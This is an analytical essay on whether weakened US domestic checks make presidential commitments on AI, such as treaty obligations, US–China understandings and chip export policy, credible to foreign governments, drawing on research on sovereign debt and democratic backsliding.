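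Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, rejects even this qualified power. He proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving a treaty would require the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. The rule is logically attractive, since it is odd that one person can undo what 67 senators had to approve. But no court has adopted it, and it would not help with most of the commitments a president is likely to make about AI. A president would probably make those without the approval of Congress or the Senate, and the rule would let a later president withdraw from them the same way.

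### Can Congress forbid an exit?

A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress four months before starting to withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty. The administration announced the exit in May 2020 without waiting, and nobody forced it to comply. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the executive branch, argued that the waiting period interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy".

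Congress went further in December 2023 to protect American membership of NATO. A section of that year's defence law bars a president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes a law allowing it. It also prohibits the government from spending money on an unauthorised exit. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, was one of the section's two main sponsors.

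A president who ignored this law would be in a weaker position than Carter was. In a 1952 case that courts still use as a guide, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has approved an action and at its "lowest ebb" when Congress has forbidden it. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where presidential authority is uncertain. Most treaty exits, including Carter's, fall into that zone, but leaving NATO would not. Powell's objection that Congress had taken no position would no longer apply.

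The executive would still have two good arguments: that nobody has standing, meaning the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue, and that treaty withdrawal belongs to the president alone, so no statute can restrict it. The Supreme Court accepted a claim similar to the second in 2015, when it struck down part of a law on the passports of Americans born in Jerusalem because that part conflicted with the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states. Recognition is a narrower power than control over treaties, so the precedent does not settle the matter. An explicit ban probably gives Congress its best chance of winning in court, but a foreign government should not rely on Congress winning.

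Even if judges enforced a ban on leaving NATO, it would guarantee only that the United States remained a formal member. If a member is attacked, the North Atlantic Treaty requires each of the others to take "such action as it deems necessary". A president could therefore keep the country in the alliance, withdraw troops from Europe and announce that he would not send them back. Similarly, a statute that stopped a president from leaving an agreement on sharing AI would do little for the other members if he could delay every delivery.

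### The withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations and agreements, by the Associated Press's count. The order followed a review he had requested in February 2025 to identify those "contrary to the interests of the United States". The most important was the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved without opposition in 1992 and which no country had ever left.

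The order did not clearly amount to a legal withdrawal. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* points out that, for UN bodies, the order defined withdrawal as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them. The United States gave formal notice later, on 27 February 2026, and will cease to be a party on 27 February 2027, because the convention requires a year's notice, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). The United States was therefore still legally a party in December 2026.

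Its membership had already lost most of its practical meaning. In 2025 the administration skipped important meetings and did not submit a mandatory report on greenhouse gas emissions. An earlier case suggests that a private group can do little about a missing report. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American environmental organisation, sued during Trump's first term to make the government submit reports under the convention. According to the Climate Litigation Database, a federal court dismissed the case in November 2018 because the group lacked standing. When the group tried again, the court held that the convention gave it no right to the information.

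The same organisation argues that because the Senate approved the convention, the Senate must also approve the exit. In January, the organisation told Reuters (2026) that it was considering a lawsuit. Koh told E&E News (*Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*) that timing was one of the first questions, since standing would be harder to show before the withdrawal was official. The February notice removed that difficulty, but no lawsuit against the exit itself appears to have followed.

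The withdrawal has come up in a different dispute, the Justice Department's lawsuit against New York over a state law that makes energy producers pay for their greenhouse gas emissions. New York argued that once the United States leaves the convention, the government can no longer claim that the state law conflicts with American foreign policy on emissions. The administration replied that leaving strengthens its case, as E&E News reports in *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law*.

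A future president could probably rejoin almost as easily as Trump left. Jean Galbraith, a law professor and co-author of the Just Security article, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so a new president would not need a second vote. The United States could be back in the convention 90 days after applying and in the Paris Agreement 30 days later. It has already joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. Nevitt and Patel call this "climate whiplash" and argue that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on commitments that may disappear with each change of administration.

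Rejoining a climate agreement repairs some of the damage because emissions accumulate over decades, but rejoining an agreement on AI might repair very little. If a president left just as the country gained a decisive lead in AI, the other members might have already lost their independence by the time a successor rejoined four years later. A year's notice before withdrawal would help them more than a later return, but only if the country kept its promises during that year.

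### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The two most prominent American understandings on AI with a rival are political commitments, the easiest kind of commitment to abandon. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached the first at a meeting in Washington in September 2026 and the second at one in Shenzhen in November.

On 26 September, after the Washington summit, the United States and China issued separate statements announcing a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's statement was one page long and contained few details. The two sides planned a dialogue on AI for November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, but had not yet signed it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports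 that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The November understanding has an even weaker basis. The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement both as requiring humans to take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes and as requiring that no "major military operation" begin without a human. The first description would cover an AI system choosing a single target, but the second might not.

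China's official account contains no such agreement. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was his own appeal, and it did not mention weapons. Xinhua did report that the two sides had agreed on an action plan for their relationship, so its account distinguished Xi's proposals from what both leaders had accepted. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how human control would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military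 AI* (2026).

None of these reports mentions a joint text of either understanding. Xi and Trump may well have agreed on the principle, and Bessent had little reason to invent it. But without a common text, the two governments can do different things and each later claim to have kept its word.

The United States could drop either understanding without notifying anyone, asking Congress or defending itself in court. The president could tell his officials to stop answering the channel, or allow the armed forces to launch an operation without human approval. China could do the same, and Xi faces no independent court or legislature. Neither side would necessarily notice if the other stopped complying with the understanding on military AI, because no inspection arrangement has been announced. The penalties would be diplomatic. The side that broke an understanding might lose the other's cooperation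 on trade, or see it automate its own forces in response. Those penalties could restrain two countries of similar strength, but they would restrain one with a decisive lead much less.

Congress may not learn the exact terms. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress strengthened in 2022, requires the State Department to publish many international agreements within 120 days of their taking effect, including some that are not legally binding. But it exempts non-binding agreements relating to the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and this exemption probably covers the understanding on military AI. The act might apply to the incident channel if a written text exists. If that text took effect on the day of the announcement, the State Department would have to publish it by 24 January 2027.

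The department has not reliably met such deadlines, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Lawfare sued in March 2026 and identified at least nine important agreements that the department had not published, including a minerals deal with Ukraine. In August a judge allowed most of the case to proceed but has not yet decided whether the department broke the law.

### Were these checks weak all along?

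The political scientists James Goldgeier and Elizabeth Saunders argued in *The Unconstrained Presidency*, a 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that checks on presidents in foreign policy had eroded long before Trump took office. Members of Congress had grown more partisan and less expert in foreign affairs, and held presidents to account less often. Presidents had moved decisions from the State Department and other agencies to a growing White House staff. After the Cold War, they also had less need to win over allies before acting.

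Presidents could abandon international commitments alone decades before the changes of 2025. Carter, a Democrat, and George W. Bush, a Republican, both withdrew from defence treaties on their own authority. Obama made the nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, partly because he could not have won a Senate vote on it, and Trump abandoned it in 2018 without needing anyone's consent. Trump could also have left the UN climate convention in his first term but chose to stay, so he did not need any new legal power to leave in 2026.

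If Goldgeier and Saunders are right, indices of domestic constraints overstate how much protection international commitments have recently lost. V-Dem's experts scored US legislative constraints at a high 0.86 in 2024, although presidents had been leaving treaties without Congress for 45 years. The fall to 0.61 in 2025 would then partly reflect the loss of checks that had never done much to protect commitments to foreign governments.

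But a smaller loss of protection can still do more damage. In the earlier example of three independent checks, cutting each one's chance of acting from 0.5 to 0.2 raised the necessary penalty from 1.14 to 2.05 times the gain. Suppose that for foreign promises each check's chance of acting started at 0.2 and fell in the same proportion, to 0.08. The chance that at least one acts would fall from 0.49 to 0.22, a smaller drop than in the earlier example, but the necessary penalty would rise from 2.05 to about 4.5 times the gain. The figures are invented, but they show why a country that started with little protection should still worry about losing more.

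Goldgeier and Saunders's argument may also hold less well for officials than for Congress. The journalist Bob Woodward reported in *Fear* (2018) that in 2017 Trump's economic adviser, Gary Cohn, took a draft letter from the president's desk to stop him ending a trade agreement with South Korea. Congress had approved the agreement by statute, but in Woodward's account it was Cohn who delayed the exit. Trump called the book a work of fiction. If the account is accurate, the United States kept its commitment because of someone the president could dismiss at any time, and advisers willing to obstruct him have become rarer in his second administration.

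Congress's control of spending was another check on the president until the pocket rescission of 2025. A promise to supply computing capacity every year has become less credible since then, because it depended on Congress being able to make a president spend the money. The change may have been smaller for a promise not to use AI against other countries, which Congress and the courts did little to protect in the first place.

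## Do weaker checks at home make a government's promises abroad less reliable?

If courts and legislatures make governments keep their word, governments with weaker checks should break more promises or find it harder to persuade others to rely on them. Sovereign debt, the money that national governments owe, is the clearest test because it leaves a clearer record than promises between rival states usually do. A bond states how much the government will pay and when, so everyone can see a missed payment. The interest rate lenders charge also shows how much they trust the borrower.

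### The democratic advantage in borrowing

North and Weingast explained how limits on the Crown helped England borrow. Schultz and Weingast (2003), in *The Democratic Advantage*, extended this idea into a general theory of rivalry between states. Lenders who can punish a leader for defaulting will lend more and charge less. A government that borrows easily can sustain a long contest without raising taxes steeply whenever its spending jumps, so the contest does less damage to its economy. Schultz and Weingast applied the theory to Britain's rivalry with France between 1688 and 1815 and to the Cold War. The side with stronger checks won both contests, but it also differed from the losing side in many other ways.

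Evidence from developing countries pointed in the opposite direction. In 2005, Sebastian Saiegh compared 80 of them between 1971 and 1997. He found that democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts, which means renegotiating them instead of paying on time (recounted in Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type*, 2012). In 2007, Archer, Biglaiser and DeRouen studied 50 developing countries between 1987 and 2003 and found that the main credit rating agencies gave democracies no better ratings than similar autocracies. Inflation, trade, growth and past defaults explained the ratings much better than regime type did.

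One possible reason is that the lenders were foreign. Kalyanpur points out in a blog post on the debate that Schultz and Weingast assumed creditors belonged to the borrower's own political system. Foreign banks, like foreign recipients of a promise to share AI power, can't vote in the country that owes them, and voters there may be glad to let them take the loss.

### The missing autocracies

Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh later argued that the earlier comparisons left out most of the autocracies that lenders distrusted, because those governments never entered the bond market. Counting each country once a year between 1987 and 2003, Moody's and Standard and Poor's rated democracies in 67 percent of cases and autocracies in only 17 percent. The rated autocracies were unusual. Many were oil-rich kingdoms such as Kuwait, or large emerging markets such as China. Inflation in rated autocracies averaged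 about 8 percent a year, compared with 28 percent in rated democracies.

A simple example shows how this can hide an advantage. Suppose a country's rating equals a score for its economy, plus 3 points if it is a democracy, and that no government seeks a rating below 8. A democracy then needs an economic score of 5 to enter the market, while an autocracy needs 8. Countries with these minimum scores all receive a rating of 8, and anyone who compares only rated countries will conclude that lenders do not care about democracy.

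To correct for this, Beaulieu and colleagues first estimated each country's chance of having a rating, then used that estimate to adjust the comparison of ratings. They included rich and poor countries from 1963 to 2008, about 2,000 yearly observations. Democracies were much more likely to have a rating, even after allowing for the size of their economies, inflation and earlier defaults. They also received better ratings. For an otherwise average borrower in the 1980s with no recent default, changing from autocracy to democracy would have raised the predicted rating from Baa3, the lowest grade that counts as a safe investment, to Aa2, the third highest.

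The finding about access to credit is more robust than the one about ratings. The ratings advantage disappears if the comparison holds income per person constant. Beaulieu and colleagues reply that democratic institutions help to make countries rich, so holding income constant removes part of the effect they want to measure. When they separated out the share of income that past institutions could explain, the advantage returned. They used death rates among early European settlers as an indicator of how those institutions had developed. Their argument is reasonable, but other economists have challenged the settler data. Much of the predicted jump in ratings also comes from the statistical model, since the raw gap between rated democracies and rated autocracies was much smaller, at only about 3 points on a 16-point scale.

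Ratings and access also measure whether lenders believed a government would pay, not whether it paid. Among the rated countries, defaults and restructurings were about equally common in democracies and autocracies, at 8 and 9 percent of observations. The debt evidence therefore better supports the claim that checks make promises believable than the claim that checks make governments keep their promises.

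The distinction between access to credit and its price also helps explain the English case. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, who dispute North and Weingast's conclusions, found that the extra interest Britain paid for being a risky borrower stayed high after 1688 and even rose in the following decades. Yet the government was borrowing far more than before. The new checks may have persuaded people to lend without persuading them to accept lower interest.

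Distrust of a government that leads in AI would probably have a similar effect. Rivals who doubted its promise would mostly refuse the bargain and prepare to defend themselves, so there might be few broken promises to count. A government with weak checks may therefore have a clean record only because few partners were willing to rely on it.

### Who controls the checks

A legislature protects lenders only if its members want the government to pay. In *Credible Commitment*, Stasavage tracked interest rates on British and French debt in the eighteenth century and found that Britain's credibility rose and fell with the party that controlled Parliament, even though the institutions of 1688 stayed in place. *What We Can Learn from the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (2015) describes two schools of thought, one holding that good institutions are enough and the other that it also matters who runs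 them and what those people want.

The second view fits modern defaults better. *Electoral Rules, Interest Group Pressures, and the Price of Democratic Default* examines why some democracies have imposed very large losses on foreign creditors. It argues that businesses with international interests want to keep those losses small because they need foreign credit themselves, and that electoral systems differ in how much influence they give such businesses. If so, foreign lenders are safest where a politically powerful domestic group would also suffer from a default. American companies that sell chips and AI services abroad might similarly suffer if the United States broke a promise to share AI's benefits. It is harder to name a powerful domestic group that would lose money if the United States used AI to dominate a rival.

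### What happens when the checks change

Comparisons between countries may reflect lasting differences unrelated to checks, so following countries as their institutions change tells us more about backsliding. *The Value of Institutions For Financial Markets* (Akitoby and Stratmann, 2009) did this for emerging economies. It found that changes in democratic rights and government accountability affected the interest rates investors demanded, beyond what the countries' economic and budget results could explain.

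*Contingent Advantage* (Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen, 2021), a study of about 245,000 bond issues by 131 governments between 1990 and 2016, found that open policymaking and limits on the executive helped governments to borrow, but mainly when money was scarce around the world. When investors had plenty of cash and few places to put it, they worried less about politics. Low borrowing costs during backsliding may therefore reflect market conditions more than confidence in a government's courts.

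Trade provides limited evidence about which checks foreigners watch. A working paper from CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, compared backsliding across the 50 American states and found no effect on their exports, but studies of whole countries have found that democratic partners trade less with a country whose democracy is eroding. The paper suggests that foreign buyers look to federal courts and national guarantees, which protect them whatever a state government does. If so, the decline of national checks since 2025 should worry them more than backsliding in the states. But the paper infers this from the absence of an effect, which may also have arisen because exporters depend too little on state governments for buyers to care.

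### Backsliding and hostility towards other states

*Democratic Backsliding and Foreign Policy* (Appel and Croco, 2024) is the most direct study of how backsliding governments treat other countries. Appel and Croco expected leaders who had escaped control at home to behave more aggressively abroad. They reasoned that confronting other countries pleases the leader's supporters, draws attention to a field where the executive outranks the legislature, and can create a crisis that justifies emergency powers. Weak checks also mean nobody punishes the leader if the confrontation goes badly.

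The data come from a database that extracts events from about 275 news sources and counts how often one state criticises, threatens or attacks another. Each of the roughly 20,000 observations covers one state's conduct towards one other state in one year between 2005 and 2018. Almost all the states whose conduct was measured were democracies. A state counted as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index had fallen by at least 5 percent within three years.

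Appel and Croco estimate that backsliding states committed about 6.6 more hostile acts a year towards each foreign state than they would have without backsliding, compared with an average of 12 across the whole sample. In the same data, democracies committed about 6.3 fewer hostile acts than non-democracies, so a backsliding democracy seems to lose an advantage of roughly that size. The effect rose to about 9 when Appel and Croco measured oversight by the legislature and government agencies instead of the quality of elections. That measure is more relevant here because the electoral index covers neither the courts nor the legislature's power to investigate.

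Cause and effect could easily run the other way, because a leader can use a foreign crisis to seize power at home. To address this, Appel and Croco fitted a statistical model to states that were not backsliding, controlling for permanent features of each pair of states, worldwide changes from year to year, and factors such as alliances, military strength and polarization. They used the model to estimate how each backsliding state would have behaved if its democracy had held steady. The effect they report is the difference between that estimate and the state's actual behavior. They also found no clear sign that hostility was already rising before backsliding began.

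These tests make it less likely that conflict came first. They cannot rule out a common cause, such as the election of a nationalist who attacks both judges and neighbouring countries because the same voters approve of both. Foreign policy would then have become more hostile even if every check had stayed strong. In the terms of the first section, the leader's aims would have changed, and the hostility might have had little to do with the chance that a check acts.

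Hostility is also only indirect evidence of whether a government keeps its promises. The database counts an angry speech and an air strike as one event each. A president could regularly insult an ally and still keep his promises to it, or praise the ally while quietly cutting off its supplies. One of Appel and Croco's examples is Hungary, which vetoed a large EU aid package for Ukraine in December 2022. The veto infuriated Hungary's partners, but Hungary had a legal right to use it. Appel and Croco also looked at cooperation, which is closer to keeping promises, and found some decline during backsliding, but the results were inconsistent.

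### When foreign commitments weaken domestic checks

Two studies suggest that international commitments can themselves contribute to backsliding. *The International Liberal Foundations of Democratic Backsliding* (Hafner-Burton and Schneider, 2023) examined 97 democracies between 1992 and 2021 and found that those more closely tied to the international economy and its institutions were more likely to backslide. Aid, trade and investment gave ambitious leaders money to reward supporters. Those leaders could also blame international bodies for domestic problems, and their foreign partners were slow to criticise them. *Eroding Democracy from the Outside In* (Meyerrose) reached a similar result for 81 democracies that had handed policy decisions to powerful international organisations. Presidents and prime ministers represent their countries in these bodies, so they gain influence while legislatures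 and parties lose it.

Some of this fits Hungary, which Hafner-Burton and Schneider studied in detail, better than the United States, which supplies much of the money in such relationships. But countries that depended on American AI would also have good reason to keep quiet while a president weakened the courts, even though those courts were part of why they had trusted the promise. Meyerrose's finding suggests that if only presidents and their appointees sat on the body that shared AI's benefits, the arrangement might weaken the legislature whose support it needed.

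### Leaders can loosen or tighten their own constraints

Much recent research finds that some autocrats face serious opposition at home and that some democratic leaders avoid it. Hyde and Saunders (2020), in *Recapturing Regime Type in International Relations*, tried to reconcile this with the older belief that democracies behave differently from autocracies. In their account, a country's institutions set a default level of constraint on its leader, meaning how exposed the leader is to punishment by people at home. The default is usually higher in democracies, but leaders anywhere can increase or reduce their own constraint by exposing themselves to more scrutiny or shielding themselves from it.

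As the American commitments described in the previous section show, a president can accept more constraint than the law requires for most agreements by asking the Senate to approve a treaty, or avoid nearly all constraint by reaching an unwritten understanding with a foreign leader. The same country, with the same Congress and courts, can therefore make one promise that is hard to break and another that is very easy to drop.

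Hyde and Saunders still think the type of government matters, because democratic and autocratic leaders cannot make these moves "with equal ease, frequency, or risk". A democratic leader who dodges the legislature may face a lawsuit, a hostile press or an angry party. On this account, backsliding lowers the default level of constraint and, by reducing those risks, also makes it easier for a leader to slip below that level. A partner therefore can't judge a promise by its form alone or by the general health of the democracy alone.

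### More vetoes, fewer agreements

An institution that can stop a leader from breaking an agreement may also be able to stop the leader from making one. Edward Mansfield, Helen Milner and Jon Pevehouse found in 2007 that the more veto holders a country had, meaning people or bodies whose consent a change of policy requires, the less likely it was to join a preferential trade agreement. Each veto holder may have supporters who would lose from the deal, and the government must satisfy or compensate all of them.

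The United States has not come close to a treaty on sharing AI, and it would be hard to find 67 senators to approve one. A president with weak opponents might therefore be the only kind of American president able to promise much. A foreign government might reasonably accept a doubtful promise if the alternative is none.

Agreements that many veto holders had to approve should last longer, for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The veto holders may block a later exit, and the agreement may have been popular enough from the start that nobody wanted to leave. Only the first effect would protect a promise that had become unpopular. The data on trade agreements, like the data on debt, omit deals that vetoes prevented.

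Vetoes can also stop a government from keeping its promises. Beaulieu and colleagues mention the downgrade of American debt in 2011, after months of conflict between a Democratic president and a Republican House. Lenders could fear that the president and Congress would fail to agree on letting the government borrow enough to pay, though they had no reason to fear that the president would refuse to pay on his own. A promise to deliver computing capacity every year could fail in the same way, since each chamber can refuse the money. A promise not to attack or coerce other countries needs no yearly vote, so additional veto holders would mostly make it more reliable.

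### Can a strong president create trust alone?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further and argue that a president can become credible without strong outside checks. Their paper *The Credible Executive* (2007) starts with a president who means well but cannot prove it, because a president who planned to abuse new powers would make the same speeches. Voters and legislators who cannot tell the two apart will refuse powers they would gladly have given to the well-meaning one. Posner and Vermeule consider this danger as serious as that of trusting the wrong person, and they think the traditional solution, in which rival branches of government restrain each other, has mostly failed.

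Posner and Vermeule propose that a president gain credibility by accepting a restriction that a badly motivated president would find too burdensome. Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the War and Navy departments during the Second World War. Both had access to secret information and could have raised the alarm if Roosevelt had misused his powers. Harry Truman won support for his policy towards the Soviet Union by working with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who had once opposed American involvement abroad. In return, Truman had to consult the Republicans and let them influence the policy. Posner and Vermeule accept that this loss of control is the main drawback of gaining credibility.

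The argument applies to AI. A president who did not want to dominate other countries would benefit greatly from being able to prove it, because rivals might otherwise attack before the president's country gained its lead in AI. But most of the devices that Posner and Vermeule propose are easier to undo after the rulings and dismissals of 2025 and 2026.

| Device | What the president could do later |
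|---|---|
| Independent commission inside the executive branch | Dismiss its members, probably without giving a reason |
| Members of the other party in senior posts | Dismiss them, though everyone would notice |
| Policies that the president's own party dislikes | Reverse them |
| Acting only together with other countries | Withdraw, or act alone |
| Openness about how the president reaches decisions | Stop publishing, but not recall what is already public |
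| Strict liability, which means paying for abuses even without proof of fault | Contest the claims, and rely on immunity from prosecution for official acts |

A president's power to dismiss a commission's members weakens the commission and also makes creating one less persuasive as a sign of good intentions. Suppose that any president gains 5 from being trusted. A well-meaning president loses 1 by creating a commission, because he gives up some control, but a president who plans abuses loses 8, because the commission would obstruct them. Only the well-meaning president will create one, so outsiders can trust a president who does. If presidents can dismiss the members at will, the president who plans abuses expects to remove them before they obstruct him, and his loss falls to perhaps 3. Both presidents will then create a commission, so its creation tells outsiders nothing about a president's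 intentions.

Vermeule's later *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013) offers a partial defence. It argues that legal protection from dismissal is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agency to be independent. Some agencies without it operate freely because politicians follow an unwritten rule against interfering, while others that have it follow the White House, Congress or an industry. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* also treats protection from dismissal as only one part of independence, alongside legal procedure and review by judges. Roosevelt could have dismissed Stimson at any time during the war, but Stimson's presence reassured people because dismissing him would have caused a scandal.

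An unwritten rule protects officials only while breaking it is politically damaging, which requires a legislature, a press and voters who react. Roosevelt's method relies on officials from an opposing party, but Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC in 2025 and evidently found the political consequences acceptable. Self-binding of this kind therefore depends on the outside checks that Posner and Vermeule hoped to do without.

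Truman's method has held up better than Roosevelt's, because a president cannot dismiss a senator. A president who gave opposition leaders in Congress full access to the government's AI projects would take a real risk, since they could keep talking after their access ended. But taking that risk would mainly reveal that president's own intentions. A foreign government worried about a change of leadership would learn only that the current president was honest, because the next one could refuse to share anything.

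### From bonds to a decisive lead

No government in the research on debt or trade stood to gain lasting power over its partners by breaking its word. Defaulting governments usually need to borrow again, and countries that cheat on trade still want to sell abroad, so the penalty remains large compared with the gain.

The simple model from the first section shows why the difference in stakes makes the results hard to transfer. In that model, the chance that at least one check acts was 0.875 with three strong, independent checks and 0.49 with three weak ones. Weaker checks therefore change a government's behaviour only if the gain from breaking the promise is between 0.49 and 0.875 of the penalty. If the gain is smaller, the government keeps its promise even when checks are weak, and if it is larger, the government breaks it even when they are strong. The gain from defaulting on many ordinary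 debts may fall below this range, which would help explain why some studies find little difference between democracies and autocracies. Those findings would not show that checks are unimportant when the gain is larger.

A decisive AI lead could push the gain from breaking a promise well above 0.875 of the penalty, where checks that only punish would fail whether they were strong or weak. If the checks could also block the breach, their strength would matter over a much wider range of gains. Strong checks would keep the government to its promise until the gain reached 7 times the penalty, while weak ones would fail at about 0.95 times. Backsliding could then matter far more for AI than it has for debt, but only if some institution can block a breach. Studies that sort governments into democracies and autocracies cannot settle this, because they do not separate the effect of a parliament that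 can forbid a default from that of voters who can only punish one.

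## Which checks bind a president whose country leads in AI?

A president could break a promise to share AI power in two ways. The government could withhold what it had promised, for example by refusing export licences for chips or cutting off partners' access to American models. Or it could use its AI against another country, through cyberattacks, new weapons or the threat of them. Most checks work differently against these two kinds of breach. In December 2026 they stood roughly as follows.

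| Check | If the government withholds what it owes | If it uses AI against another country |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | No law requires it to deliver | No law on AI forbids it |
| Appropriations | Congress can grant money, but a president may let it lapse | Congress can refuse new money, but existing systems keep running |
| Intelligence oversight | Little relevance | Some members of Congress learn of it, often afterwards, and have no veto |
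| Courts | They can enforce a clear statute if someone is entitled to sue | They are unlikely to hear the case, or to hear it in time |
| Export licensing | The executive controls it and could use it to commit the breach | Little relevance |
| Refusal by companies | They can sue, but cannot ship without a licence | They can withhold their models, but a president may find another supplier |

### What the pending bills would do

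Three proposals in Congress on frontier AI (the most capable models) come closest to filling the gap in statute, but none is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The department answers to the president, so the bills would mainly give the executive more power over companies.

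Hashim and colleagues describe two proposed laws, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, as controls on companies and mention no new power for Congress or the courts over the government's own use of AI. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing advanced models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, even internal. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

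Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would restrain the executive slightly more. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work on a model for 45 days on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A longer suspension would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days without a new one. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way.

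These limits would protect a developer from an arbitrary order but would do little for another country. According to the summary, only the developer could challenge an order. The summary's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity", so the act would probably not cover a government that used a model against a rival under an existing legal power. A president could also use export controls to cut off a partner without claiming a catastrophic risk.

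The executive has acted without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also write that the MONITOR Act's approvals would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, companies already need the executive's approval in practice, though Congress has passed no law requiring it. A statute would at least put such decisions in writing and could let a judge review them.

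### Money and secret briefings

Partners who were owed subsidised access or computing capacity would depend on Congress's power over spending, which pocket rescissions have weakened. Law360's *States Sue Trump Over 'Theft' Of $810M Congressional Funds* reports that California and six other states have sued over the cancellation of $810 million in September 2026, calling it "tantamount to theft". States that lost money for their own programmes may be in a better position to sue than the aid groups that sued unsuccessfully in 2025. Courts would probably treat a foreign government more like the aid groups.

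Intelligence oversight gives Congress information but no veto. By law the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities and report covert actions to them, though in exceptional cases he may tell only eight congressional leaders. The Defense Department must report sensitive military cyber operations to other committees within 48 hours. Members who object can protest in private or try to cut a programme's budget, but they cannot lawfully publish classified information, and they rely on the agencies for their facts. They therefore have a reasonable chance of slowing a programme that takes years to build, but much less chance of stopping a single operation.

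### The order against state AI laws

States can check both AI companies and the federal government. Laws in California, New York and Illinois address the risks of frontier models, which makes state governments a source, outside the president's control, of information about those models.

In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to contest state AI rules in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" rules from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard that would burden companies as little as possible. On 1 July, two days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules could override a law like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic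 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override such a law.

Congress did not pass a law to support the order, and no court had ruled on Colorado's 2024 law when the state replaced it. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued over the law. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which according to the privacy group dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had amended the law before. But the administration got a weaker law without winning in court. A company or agency that resisted a president over a promise to foreigners would face similar pressure, probably with fewer voters on its side.

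The next Congress may protect states' power to regulate AI. Trahan's July bill would have stopped states from adding new requirements that developers disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but her November revision would allow stricter state laws.

### Selling access to chips

Export controls let the US government decide which countries may buy advanced American chips, and *Chips for Peace* relies on them to punish member countries that break the rules. But the executive branch grants the export licences, and Trump has sold them since 2025.

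In April 2025 the administration barred Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from shipping its H20 chip to China. It reversed the decision after Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. By late 2025 it was allowing sales of the more powerful H200 to vetted Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told congressional investigators in December 2026 that Trump had personally asked for half the proceeds of the H200 sales. Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* that Huang offered 15 percent and they settled on 25.

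The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member of the House, argues that the payments broke this rule (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly warned that handing over a share of profits had no legal basis, and the administration then devised a 25 percent tariff. This account needs some caution because it comes from a political newsletter that relies on Meeks's description of a private interview (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales*). If the account is accurate, a company lawyer's objection changed the form of the payment but did not stop the sale.

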